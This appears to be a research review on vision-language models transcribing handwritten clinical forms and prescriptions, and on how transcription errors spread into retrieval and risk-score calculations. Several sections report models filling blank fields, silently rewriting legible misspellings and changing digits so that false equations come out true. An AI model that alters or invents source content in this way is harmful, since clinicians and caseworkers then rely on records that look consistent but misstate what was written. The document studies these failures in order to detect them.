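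Accuracy varied greatly between parts of the form. In the general medical history, which is mostly tick-boxes, the best model's median accuracy was 96%. In the section for test results, where the writing is cramped and often illegible, no model's median was above 56%. Free text was even harder, and the best model had a word error rate of 50%. Some of those errors were probably harmless. In one free-text field, labelled "other", no model got any entry exactly right, but many of the answers were close in meaning.

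The models were also much better at common answers than at rare ones. On fields with a fixed list of answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.91 out of 1 when common answers counted for more, but 0.66 when every answer counted equally. The models may choose the most probable answer when they are unsure, though 49 forms are too few to settle this. Guessing this way would be a problem in medicine, where a rare answer, such as an earlier ectopic pregnancy, is often the one that matters.

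The models almost always filled in certain fields that were blank. Averaged over seven models, the rates were 96–100% for the four worst fields: the method used to estimate the due date, family history of diabetes, family history of tuberculosis, and HIV status at the first visit. Pather and colleagues attribute the due-date errors to the layout of the boxes, which the models took as a sign that someone had chosen an option.

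The instructions may also be partly responsible. They required the models to write "0" for "Empty/No" in the due-date and family-history boxes, which is the missing-equals-normal convention again. A model that followed them would record that the family had no tuberculosis even if nobody had asked.

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India. No model was best on all four measures, one of which counts fabrications, meaning any value a model gives for a field when the page has nothing for it. The benchmark separates fabrications by severity, so an invented drug counts as more serious than an invented clinic address. The most severe group also includes wrong guesses at a drug's active ingredient, which the models had to infer because prescriptions usually give only the brand name.

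### Correcting what the writer wrote

Vision-language models also change text that is clearly legible. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured this with a test called FaithC4. They took 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean and altered about 5% of the characters on each page. In one version they scrambled the inner letters of some words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), in another they swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), and in a third they substituted random letters. They turned the altered text into sharp page images and had 15 systems transcribe it. A faithful transcript would keep every alteration.

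On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of two traditional OCR programs by at most 0.7 percentage points. The rise was 0.1 to 3.4 points for vision-language models specialised in OCR. It was 0.6 to 6.9 points for all but one of the general-purpose models. The exception was Gemini-3-Flash, with a rise of at most 0.2 points. The table shows some of the results for scrambled words:

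| System | Words wrong on clean pages | Unaltered words wrong on scrambled pages | Errors on scrambled words that restored the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 0.40% | 0.57% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.35% | 0.41% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73% | 2.45% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.35% | 2.18% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40% | 2.93% | 31% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialised in OCR) | 0.42% | 3.76% | 59% |

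The percentages in the last column are shares of each system's *errors*, not of all scrambled words. The models copied most scrambled words correctly. For example, olmOCR got just under 5% of them wrong, including the roughly 3% it silently corrected.

The third column shows that scrambling a few words made several models misread other words that the researchers had not changed. Qwen3-VL-4B made about seven times as many errors on these unchanged words as on clean pages. A test on clean pages would not have predicted this, since Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B were equally accurate on those. In a clinic, this could mean that one misspelled or unusual word makes a model less reliable on the rest of the page, although Lee and colleagues tested only clean print, not handwriting.

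Gemini-3-Flash rewrote none of the scrambled words, so a vision-language model can avoid this fault. The experiments do not show what makes it different. Size alone probably does not explain the difference, because larger Qwen models were more accurate on clean pages but not consistently more faithful on altered ones.

To look for the cause, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B for that word only. The model gave the original word instead of the printed one for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with lookalike letters, but never for words made of random letters, which leave nothing recognisable to restore. At several stages of processing, it drew more on the part of the image containing the word when the word was altered than when it was normal, so it had not simply overlooked the changes. It restored the original when its internal representation of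 the altered word stayed close to that of the original.

This problem mostly affected short words. The model restored 8–10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more. The researchers did not alter words of fewer than four letters, so the results don't cover the many clinical abbreviations that short. Sometimes the model instead gave a prominent word from elsewhere on the page. In a listing for an audiobook about the keto diet, for example, it read an altered "health" as "keto".

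Telling two small models to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing reduced the damage by roughly 30–50%, but also made them slightly less accurate on clean pages.

Karamolegkou and colleagues found a similar difference between the two kinds of software when they altered letters in their Greek texts. Character error rates rose by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points for the vision-language models and by 2.8 to 6.1 points for the traditional programs. The models may have been correcting the altered words, but the researchers point out that unfamiliar letter sequences may simply be harder for the models to read. Reordering the words without changing their letters had little effect.

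Models can still make mistakes with identifiers such as patient numbers, even though these have no correct spelling to restore. Lee and colleagues tested how well systems could find ten-character product codes in 150 real documents. The median score was 93.5% when an OCR system transcribed the page and a language model then searched the text, and 68.6% when a vision-language model read the page directly. Most of the vision-language models were small, and the best scored 93.8%, so the results support testing a model on identifiers more than they support ruling out direct reading.

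### When the sums are wrong

Some of the newest models make similar corrections to numbers. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from real people's handwritten digits and had models transcribe them. They counted it as a repair if a model wrote the correct product, 333. Because a model might also misread a 5 as a 3 for ordinary reasons, they used each model's other misreadings to estimate how many repairs would occur by accident.

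GPT-6 Luna made 31 repairs in 900 readings (3.4%), when ordinary misreading would account for about 4. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 (1.2%), against an expected 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 (1.1%), against an expected 2.9, and that difference is too small to rule out ordinary misreading.

When AI models transcribe an image of a false equation, they sometimes change a digit to make the equation true. Poor image recognition does not explain these repairs, because the ten openly available models tested changed digits that they had read correctly when asked for the digit alone. When the same equations were given as typed text, the models repaired at most 0.7% of them. On photographs of handwritten solutions, they replaced a wrong value with the correct one in 7–32% of readings.

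If a benefits claimant adds up their income wrongly on a paper form, the wrong total is useful to the caseworker because it suggests that a figure may be wrong or missing. If an AI system silently corrects the total, the file will look consistent and the caseworker will have no reason to ask the claimant about the figures.

### Text that nobody can read

An AI system should say when it cannot read a passage. If a model accepted instructions, Gardella and colleagues told it not to invent missing text and to write "ilegible" in brackets where it could not read the page. In one region with no recoverable text, most of the models they examined still wrote plausible words. Different models wrote different words, which is strong evidence that the words did not come from the page. It also suggests that comparing transcripts from two models could expose some inventions. Another model, Surya, often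 turned unclear Spanish words into English ones, so a model's guesses may be worse in languages that were less common in its training data.

Recent models do better in at least one setting. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) describes a test of seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on printed codes far too small to read. The models could answer that a code was unreadable, and they rarely claimed to have read one. This is encouraging, but a code gives a model little to guess from, whereas half a drug name often suggests the rest. The maternity form also had no option for "unreadable", so the task's design may explain some of the difference.

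People can sometimes read text that models cannot. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, split eight-letter words in half and printed the halves on top of each other in red and green. Human participants read all of them, but the best model, GPT-5, read 20%. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to be careful with forms where someone has stamped over the writing. If a model cannot read an entry, a person looking at the original still might.

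A model can also learn to be more careful with partly hidden text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a test called KIE-HVQA from images of documents such as identity cards, receipts and prescriptions, with some of the text blurred or covered. It applies a rule to each character:

- If the character is clear, copy it.
- If it is partly hidden but a person could still recognise it, copy it and mark it as doubtful.
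- If nobody could recognise it, leave a space.

In one example, the word "Beautiful" has its "e" partly covered and its "t" and "i" completely covered. The model should mark the "e" as doubtful and leave spaces for the "t" and "i", even though any reader could guess them. This matters more in a surname or an identity number, where the visible characters may not determine the hidden ones.

He and colleagues trained a small model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, in two stages. It first learned from worked examples. Then, for each image, it produced a group of answers, and a program gave each answer a reward based on how well it matched the correct one. The program compared the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final text separately, using this measure of similarity:

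similarity = 1 − (edits needed / length of the longer text)

The reward was a weighted sum of the three similarities. Training then made answers more likely if their reward *r* was above the group average, using the score (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation. Scoring the unclear characters separately was important. A model rewarded only for clear characters scored 44 out of 100 on the unclear ones, while the model trained on all three similarities scored 61.

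The trained model scored 58 overall, compared with 30 for GPT-4o and 35 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The worked examples alone had brought it to 52, so most of the improvement came from them. Its performance on ordinary OCR tasks hardly changed, which suggests that caution about hidden text need not make a model worse at reading clear text.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other models, which had no training on the rule. Some of the trained model's practice material also came from the same collection of receipts as part of the test. All these models are now old, and a score of 58 still leaves many errors. Under the rule, a space left for a hidden character can look like an ordinary space between words, so a visible mark would be safer in a medical record.

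Other benchmarks reward guessing. One of the scores in RxScribe Bench rises whenever a model attempts a hard-to-read field, even if the answer is wrong. Somil and colleagues count a blank in such a field as a miss because their human annotators could work out what was written. That is reasonable for a dose that a pharmacist could decipher, but a developer who chose a model by this score alone could end up with the one that guesses most.

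## How far do transcription errors spread, and how can they be caught?

A transcription error often causes harm later, when other software searches the transcript, quotes from it or calculates with it. That software usually works without the original page, so a misread word looks the same as a correct one. Several checks can catch such errors, but each misses some. For example, comparing two AI models' transcripts of the same page won't reveal a mistake that both models made.

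### One misread word

Suppose the handwritten page in the chest-pain file says "allergic to penicillin", and a model transcribes it as "allergic to penicillamine", a real but different drug. A doctor then asks the hospital's AI system whether the patient is allergic to penicillin.

Many such systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*. A search program finds the passages in the records that best match the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. If the search looks for the exact word "penicillin", it won't find this passage, and the model may answer that the records mention no penicillin allergy. If the search goes by similarity of meaning, it may well find the passage, but the model will report an allergy to penicillamine.

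In both cases the doctor reads a clean sentence that shows no sign of the bad handwriting. The failed search is probably more dangerous, because an allergy to an unexpected drug might make the doctor check the page, while "no allergy recorded" gives no reason to.

### How much accuracy the errors cost

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, built a test called OHRBench to measure the loss at each stage. It has 8,561 page images, from sources such as legal, financial and administrative documents, and 8,498 questions with known answers. The researchers compared transcripts that people had corrected with transcripts from six automatic systems of the time, of which the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best:

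| Stage | Score with corrected transcripts | Score with the best automatic transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Search: how much of the supporting passage it returns | 70.0 | 59.2 |
| Answer, when the model gets the right page | 43.9 | 37.5 |
| Search and answer together | 36.1 | 31.1 |

The scores are low even with corrected transcripts, partly because the answering models were small. The relative loss, about 14–15% in each row, is more informative. The loss depended heavily on where the answer was. The search score fell from 81.2 to 74.6 when the answer was in plain text, but from 70.3 to 38.2 when it was in a chart.

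The researchers then damaged the corrected transcripts in two ways. *Semantic noise* is wrong content, which they produced by running OCR on distorted page images. *Formatting noise* changes only the markup, for example by adding bold commands or storing a table in a different format. Severe semantic noise cut most search and answer scores by nearly half. Formatting noise hardly affected scores on questions about plain text. On questions about tables, formulas and charts, it lowered scores by at most 12.7% at the search stage and 9.1% at the answer stage.

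Formatting can also carry meaning. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, Wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract with a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 a day. Someone had crossed out the earlier terms, 90 days and $5,000. The OCR software copied every character correctly but dropped the crossing-out, so the transcript read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The language model did not identify which terms applied and attributed the conflict to drafting errors in the contract.

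Their benchmark has 570 documents (3,402 pages) of kinds that cause trouble in business and government work. They tested ten OCR systems, and the averages for some of the document types show how loosely the quality of a transcript can be related to the quality of the answers:

| Document type | Transcription score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Varied fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Watermarks behind the text | 80.5% | 90.2% |
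| Meaning carried by styling, such as underlining or colour | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Tables that run across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |

Watermarked and styled documents had similar transcription scores, but their answer scores differed by 37 percentage points. A watermark garbles a few characters, and the language model can often work them out from context, but it cannot recover a crossing-out that is missing from the transcribed text.

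Sun and colleagues found losses at both the search and answer stages, but for styled documents most of the loss came at the answer stage. When PaddleOCR-VL, one of the best OCR systems, transcribed these documents, the search score was 11 points lower than with a perfect transcript, and the share of correct answers was 41 points lower. So the search usually found the right passage, but the model then misinterpreted it. For very long pages, such as till receipts, both measures fell by about 20 points, which suggests that the search was failing.

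The 52.8% probably overstates the risk for ordinary questions, because the researchers wrote the questions for styled documents by hand and made them refer to the styling, such as red text. But people often cross things out on paper forms, and a drug chart on which the old dose looks as valid as the new one is dangerous.

In this benchmark, giving the answering model the page image instead of the transcript raised correct answers on styled documents from 40% to 52%, but lowered the average over all document types from 74% to 53%. It might work better to use the transcript by default and the image for pages with crossings-out, though the researchers did not test this.

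### What each check can catch

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a link from each value to the page image | Any misreading, if someone looks | Errors that nobody has a reason to look for |
| Require an exact supporting quotation | Values that the answering model invented or changed | Misreadings already in the transcript |
| Range and consistency rules | Impossible values, totals that don't add up | Plausible wrong values |
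| Two independent readings | Errors that only one reader makes | Errors that both make |
| Send low-confidence fields to a person | Errors where the model was unsure | Confident errors |

The link to the image comes first because when another check raises a doubt, someone has to look at the page. The Danish National Archives kept such links when they transcribed death certificates from 1915–43, a collection of 1.57 million scanned pages. *The AI processes of HDAR* (Mygind, 2024) describes how the project created a file for each relevant image, with the image's location, the name and version of each model, and the time it ran. For every handwritten field, the file also holds the model's five best readings and their confidence scores, whereas most transcription systems would keep only the top reading. In one example, the top reading of a name is "Rasmus Rasmussen Stougaard", and the alternatives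 include "Staugaard", "Stengaard" and "Hougaard". A researcher who cannot find Stougaard in the population register can try the other spellings or open the image.

A quotation check is simple to automate. The answering model must copy the words that support its answer, and a program confirms that those exact words appear in the transcript. This would stop the model from making up an allergy, but a transcription error such as "allergic to penicillamine" would pass because the words are in the transcript. The check also cannot support a negative answer such as "no allergy recorded", because there is nothing to quote. To support that answer, the system would have to list the pages it searched and say which of them it could not read.

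A missing page or passage is especially hard to notice. *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (2026), which covers the archive of a Russian rocket pioneer, warns that a partial transcript "reads as a complete text with the middle silently missing". The project therefore publishes only files it has transcribed in full, and it instructs the model to mark doubtful words and unreadable passages. A hospital could at least compare the number of pages scanned with the number transcribed.

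Range rules would catch a dose ten times the maximum, but not an income of £7,100 where the claimant wrote £1,100. Consistency rules can catch some errors that produce plausible values. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a common screening test for dementia, has eleven part-scores that should add up to the written total. If they don't, the model may have misread a number or the doctor may have added wrongly, so the program should flag the form without changing the numbers. The check can't catch either error if the model changes a digit to make the sum correct, as some models in the previous section did.

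The rules themselves can be wrong. Denmark changed the layout of its death certificates several times, and Mygind notes that doctors sometimes used up old forms after a new one came out. Software that relied on the year of death to determine the layout would have looked for some of the facts in the wrong boxes, so the project had to identify the layout from each image.

Confidence thresholds can work well for some fields and be nearly useless for others. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a system in which staff look over every draft and review it in full if the model's confidence is below 0.99 for any field. Of the 2,702 pages that met the threshold, only 19 (0.7%) contained an error, and 97.2% of the pages with errors went to full review. But in the part of the record with the owner's details, only 0.6%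 of pages met the threshold. Staff check nearly all of those pages in full, comparing the names with national identity records, so the model mainly saves them typing.

A threshold chosen for one system also cannot be reused in another without checking. In one of the Danish examples, the model gives "widow" a score of 1.0 and "unmarried" 0.64 for the same box. A person has only one marital status, so these scores cannot both be probabilities, and the project would need to check a sample of pages to learn what a given score means.

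Notes that software drafts from speech need somewhat different checks. The software first transcribes a recorded consultation, and a language model then condenses the transcript into a note, so errors can enter at either step. If the note says the lungs were clear when nobody examined them, comparing each statement with the transcript should expose the error. An omission is harder to find. If the patient mentioned that her father died young of a heart attack and the note leaves this out, every statement in the note may still be correct. To catch the omission, someone has to search the transcript for facts missing from the note, or the system has to ask the clinician about doubtful points before filing it. Once the clinic deletes the recording, nobody can check the transcript against it for words the software misheard.

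### When two readers make the same mistake

Suppose two models each misread 500 of 10,000 fields. If their errors are independent, both will misread about 25 of the same fields (5% of 5%), often in different ways, so comparing the two transcripts will expose nearly all the errors. But if 200 of the errors are identical, because both models misread a crossed-out number the same way or replace a rare word with the same common one, the comparison will miss at least 200 wrong values, and staff may trust those values more because the transcripts match.

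Models with similar training are likely to share errors of this kind, because they have learned to predict the same words. They may be less likely to agree when they have no clues to the wording, as with the illegible passage in the Uruguayan archive.

Two methods of transcribing a form should share fewer errors if they work in different ways. A typist may hit the wrong key and a scanner may miss a faint tick, but they will seldom get the same answer wrong in the same way. In the Brazilian health survey described in *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, health workers typed in every questionnaire and software separately read the marks from a scan. The two versions differed on 2.67% of answers when first compared, and the team settled each difference by checking the paper.

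Traditional OCR can also give a vision-language model a second reading of the page. *Judge a Book by Its Cover* (Gutteridge, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on handwritten English documents of two or three pages, using a language model to count the serious errors. GPT-4o, now an old model, made 1.79 serious errors per document from the images alone and 1.21 when it also had an OCR transcript.

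The researchers also found that a lower character error rate can come with a higher number of serious errors. Gemma 3, a smaller model, got 2.3% of characters wrong when it read the images and 2.9% when it corrected an OCR transcript without seeing them. But it made 4.32 serious errors per document when reading the images, against 3.17 when correcting the transcript. This fits their concern that such models insert text that is plausible but wrong.

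### Pipelines on real records

In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used agreement between two models to decide which forms people should check. The forms were scanned dementia screening tests from clinics in Houston, Texas. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini each read every page. The system accepted the result if they agreed on the type of form and every score. Otherwise, a person would decide.

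| Form | Scores correct, best single model | Pages where the models agreed | Scores correct on those pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Mental State Examination | 97.5% | 70% | 98.5% |
| Montreal Cognitive Assessment | 91.1% | 37% | 96.9% |
| Mini-Cog, scoring page | 94.7% | 82% | 98.7% |
| Mini-Cog, clock drawing | 75.3% | 39% | 93.8% |

Overall, the two models agreed on 63.8% of pages, and 97.5% of the scores on those pages were correct. Hsu and colleagues present this as an improvement on the best single model's 88%, but the 88% covers all pages, and the pages on which two models agree are likely to be easier. The system accepts a page only if both models give the same scores, so both models made the same errors in the remaining 2.5%. Both models come from OpenAI, and a model from another company might have exposed some of these errors.

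The 63.8% also includes pages that were not test forms, which the models nearly always agreed to set aside. On the four kinds of form in the table, the models agreed on about 57% of pages.

Better software may not eliminate errors in transcribing the clock drawings, in which patients draw a clock showing a given time. On these pages, 62% of the errors involved ambiguous drawings or marks. For example, if both hands are the same length and point to 12 and 4, the clock could show 12:20 or 4:00. The software would be most useful if it flagged the drawing as ambiguous, which a doctor assessing possible dementia may want to know anyway.

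The same team also ran tests on questionnaires about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which parents and teachers fill in mostly by circling numbers. GPT-5.4-mini alone got 97.5% of those scores right. When the researchers reviewed the errors of a slightly different version, they judged that 17% were invented marks and attributed another 24% to poor scans. In the team's earlier work on death certificates, a model correctly extracted the immediate cause of death in 86.3% of cases, but only 75.7% when the certificate was handwritten. Researchers who used those results unchecked would have the wrong cause for about a quarter of the handwritten certificates.

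For 10,000 dementia tests, Hsu and colleagues estimate a cost of $1,480 for manual entry, $122 for one model alone, and $722 for two models with human review. The last figure is probably too low because it assumes that people review about 36% of pages, the rate across all the documents in the study. The models agreed less often on test forms, so more of those pages would need review. Even so, the realistic alternative to automatic reading is often no usable data. Of 1,204 patients aged 50 or over with a scanned Mini-Cog in 2025, only 0.5% had the result in a searchable field.

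The savings are much larger for long printed documents. Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The American Medical Directory Panel*, transcribed the 1912 and 1921 editions of a national register of doctors, each with around 140,000–150,000 entries. They compared the results with *double entry*, in which two people type each record independently and a third resolves the differences. Double entry cost €14.70 per page, while commercial OCR and a language model cost about €0.03, not counting the time people spent building the system and reviewing its output.

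| Method (1921 edition) | Its entries that matched a manual entry | Manual entries it found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, written by AI coding agents, applied to OCR text | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Language model using page images and OCR text | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| The two methods above, combined | 98.0% | 98.3% |

The fixed rules did better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older language model, and combining the two helped only a little. Both relied on the same OCR text, so the comparison could not expose every error in it.

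The directory also shows how one error can spread through a file. It names each town once, above all the doctors who practise there, so software that misses a heading can assign all the doctors under it to the wrong town. The language model's output matched the manual entry on birth year for 96% of the doctors, but on city for only 86%. Missing a patient's name at the top of a bundle of scanned pages could cause the same problem, with worse consequences.

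Dahl and colleagues are careful to call these figures agreement, not accuracy, because the typists made errors too. If the software is wrong with probability *e*m and the typists with probability *e*r, and they make independent errors that never coincide, then

agreement = (1 − *e*m) × (1 − *e*r)

If the software got 2% of values wrong and the typists got 1% wrong, the two versions would agree on 97% of values. Anyone who took the typed version as the truth would conclude that the software was wrong 3% of the time. Shared errors would lower that estimate, because the two versions would match even where both were wrong.

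But typists can be very accurate. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 papers from 1978 to 2008 and found pooled error rates of 0.14% of fields for double entry, 0.29% for single entry and 0.74% for optical scanning. The 2.5% error rate on the ADHD questionnaires is high by comparison, although the forms and the ways of counting errors differ.

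People did much worse at *abstraction*, which means reading through a medical record and picking out the facts a study needs. The pooled error rate was 6.57%, and individual results ranged from 0.7% to nearly 28%. Abstraction is the fairer comparison for an AI system reading a whole patient file because the two tasks are more alike.

Human reviewers also miss errors. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16–30% for visual inspection in other fields, and suggest that checking data by eye is probably less effective than automatic checks during entry. A reviewer who sees the model's reading beside the image may simply approve it. If the reviewer types the value from the image before seeing the model's version, the hospital gets a second, independent reading, though this takes some extra typing.

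## When does an incomplete record still settle the decision?

If a decision follows an explicit rule, such as a points score or an income limit, a short program can check exactly whether the missing facts could change it. In one experiment, this check roughly halved the number of questions a system had to ask, without reducing accuracy. In the same experiment, treating missing findings as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a risk category. The check works less well without an explicit rule, and when many facts are missing, few decisions are settled.

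### The lowest and highest possible score

Many medical scores give points for each risk factor and compare the total with a threshold. If some items are missing, a program can still calculate the lowest total they allow (*S*min) and the highest (*S*max). With a threshold *T*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, give the test as two conditions:

- determinable if *S*min ≥ *T* or *S*max < *T*
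- not determinable if *S*min < *T* ≤ *S*max

One example is CHADS2, a score for the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. An earlier stroke counts for 2 points, while heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more count for 1 each. A total of 2 or more means high risk. A patient who has had a stroke is therefore at high risk even if the rest of the record is blank. If only diabetes is unknown and the patient has none of the other risk factors, the total can't exceed 1, so the risk is not high. But if the patient has high blood pressure and none of the others, the total could be 1 or 2, and somebody needs to find out about the diabetes. Language models often get such cases wrong, even when they can explain the score correctly.

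The HEART score for chest pain has five items, each worth up to 2 points:

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of the pain | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious |
| Electrocardiogram | Normal | Nonspecific changes | Significant ST depression |
| Age | Under 45 | 45–64 | 65 or over |
| Risk factors | None | 1 or 2 | 3 or more, or known artery disease |
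| Troponin | Normal | Up to twice the normal limit | More than twice the limit |

A total of 0–3 is low risk, 4–6 is moderate and 7–10 is high. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain*, a review of early studies, gives the average chance of a heart attack, a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery, or death within six weeks as 0.9%, 12% and 65% in the three groups.

With two thresholds instead of one, the category is determinable if the lowest and highest totals fall in the same band. Suppose only troponin is missing:

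| Points from the other four items | Possible total | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–2 | Low |
| 1 | 1–3 | Low |
| 2 | 2–4 | Low or moderate |
| 3 | 3–5 | Low or moderate |
| 4 | 4–6 | Moderate |
| 5 | 5–7 | Moderate or high |
| 6 | 6–8 | Moderate or high |
| 7 or 8 | 7–10 | High |

A system that needs only the category should ask for troponin if the patient has 2, 3, 5 or 6 points, and has no reason to ask otherwise.

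The 67-year-old woman with chest pain has 2 points for her age. Suppose her pain is only slightly suspicious, her electrocardiogram is normal, and her family doctor's handwritten page lists no risk factors and says "no previous MI". Her total could be anything from 2 to 4, which spans two risk categories, so the system should ask for troponin. If the software drops the "no", she gets 2 more points for artery disease, the range becomes 4 to 6, and the category looks settled. The check assumes every recorded value is true, so a transcription error can make an important missing value look unimportant.

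### Settled by which rule?

A missing fact can matter under one rule and not under another. *The Fast and the Furious*, a review of ways to rule out heart attacks quickly, notes that a patient can have a low HEART score despite a positive troponin test. In one American study of 1,070 patients, five people with a heart attack had low-risk scores, and all five had positive results on repeated troponin tests. The stricter HEART Pathway therefore requires both a score of 0–3 and two negative troponin tests before a patient counts as low risk. A patient with 0 points and no troponin result counts as low risk under the plain score but still needs both tests under the Pathway.

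Pommier, Portella and colleagues (2026), in *Chest pain in the emergency room*, looked at how patients fare when the first four items alone keep the score low. Of 1,807 people who came to a French hospital with chest pain in 2019, 653 (36%) had 0 or 1 points without troponin. The researchers found no deaths, heart attacks or urgent artery procedures among them in the next 45 days, which puts the true rate below about 0.46%. They may have missed some events, though, because they searched only hospital and regional emergency records and did not contact the patients. They recommend using the four-item score alongside troponin tests, not in place of them, because modern troponin protocols miss fewer than 0.2% of cases. A system that reports "low risk, troponin not needed" should therefore make clear that the blood test isn't needed for the score, but that the doctor may still want one.

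### Letting code decide what to ask

In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) used a system in which a language model reads clinical notes and ordinary code works out what follows from them. For each input to a score, the model marks the finding as present, absent or unknown and quotes its evidence. If the quotation isn't in the note, the code changes the finding to unknown. The code then works out which categories are still possible. If only one is, the system gives that category as its answer. Otherwise it asks the clinician about a gap that could change the category, and recalculates after each reply. If no question can settle the category, it abstains.

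The experiment covered 1,200 invented patients, 200 for each of six calculators. Besides HEART, the calculators were CURB-65 for pneumonia, qSOFA for suspected sepsis, PERC and Wells for blood clots in the lungs, and Cockcroft-Gault, which estimates kidney function to guide drug dosing. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out of the note, and Vera Zúñiga chose the cases so that half were not determinable. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, some of which contained traps such as negations, unusual units or values from an earlier visit.

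A program played the clinician. In its ideal form, it answered truthfully, though the troponin result was not yet available in 10% of cases. In its noisy form, it could not answer 10% of questions, answered 5% incorrectly, and gave a quarter of its numerical answers as a range.

The table compares five policies. In the first three and the last, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the note and code makes the decision. The fourth is an agent, the stronger model Claude Opus 5.5, which reads the note and chooses at each turn whether to ask, run the calculator or answer.

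| Policy | Correct category, ideal clinician | Questions per case, ideal clinician | Category too low, ideal clinician | Correct category, noisy clinician | Category too low, noisy clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every gap | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Ask only about gaps that could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| The same, and confirm doubtful readings | 99.7% | 0.90 | 0.1% | 87.2% | 0.3% |
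| Agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% | 83.5% | 0.5% |
| Treat missing findings as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% | 88.0% | 8.4% |

Checking the bounds cut the number of questions by 48% because about half of the gaps could not affect the category. The agent came close to this reduction without being told which gaps mattered, but 9.5% of its questions were irrelevant. With the noisy clinician, it also answered prematurely in 2.7% of cases, whereas the policies that computed bounds over every gap never did.

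The accuracy figures for the noisy clinician are misleading. They count an abstention as an error, and the policies that ask had to abstain whenever the clinician could not answer the one question that mattered. The policy that treats missing findings as normal hardly ever asks, so it avoids these abstentions and has the highest accuracy with this clinician. A hospital that compared the policies by overall accuracy would therefore pick it, although it is the most dangerous, placing about 28 times as many patients in too low a category as the policies that checked the bounds. When it did answer, it was right 89–91% of the time, compared with about 97–98% for the policies that asked about all gaps or only the relevant ones.

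For the "too low" columns, Vera Zúñiga replaced each abstention with the highest-risk category still possible. This *higher-risk fallback* is one way to act when the missing fact can't be obtained and someone still has to make a decision. A patient with 2 points and no troponin result would count as moderate risk. Some patients get more care than they need as a result. With the noisy clinician, 9.6–12.9% ended up in too high a category. In an emergency department, that is usually better than putting patients in too low a category, though a hospital with no free beds might find it hard to sustain.

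In the experiment, this design was no more accurate than a strong agent. The two did equally well with an ideal clinician. On 559 notes rewritten to resemble hurried ones, with abbreviations, typing errors and text copied from earlier entries, the agent chose the right category in 99.8% of cases and the bounds policy in 98.6%. Much of that difference seems to come from the small model that read the notes, because the same policy scored 99.5% with another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which runs on a laptop. The better argument for the design is that anyone can inspect the code and see why it asked a question or stopped asking.

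The two small models also made different mistakes. Qwen marked 17% of the findings that the notes recorded as absent as unknown, so the system asked about them. This added about 0.3 questions per case and did not reduce accuracy. Haiku marked an unmentioned finding as absent roughly once in 45 cases. That error is worse because the system then doesn't ask about the finding.

The system can catch some of these errors by asking the clinician to confirm readings. When it asked about readings that could affect the category and had a confidence below 0.9, it caught 9 errors in the 1,200 cases with hardly any extra questions. Raising the limit to 0.99 caught 19 errors but nearly doubled the total number of questions, to 1.7 per case.

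All of these accuracies are probably higher than they would be in real use. The notes were tidier and more complete than real ones, and a model from the same family as Haiku wrote them. In a small comparison with notes written by Qwen, this seemed to give Haiku an advantage of about 3 percentage points. Real clinicians also get tired of questions and misunderstand them, which the simulation did not include. The differences between policies are more likely to hold in real use, particularly the difference between asking and assuming.

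### Why missing-equals-normal errs in one direction

In most of these scores, abnormal findings add points and normal ones add nothing. A program that treats every missing finding as normal therefore reports *S*min, the bottom of the range, as the patient's score. If the program has read the rest of the note correctly, the true score can only be the same or higher, which is why nearly all of this policy's errors in the experiment were categories that were too low. The higher-risk fallback uses the top of the range instead.

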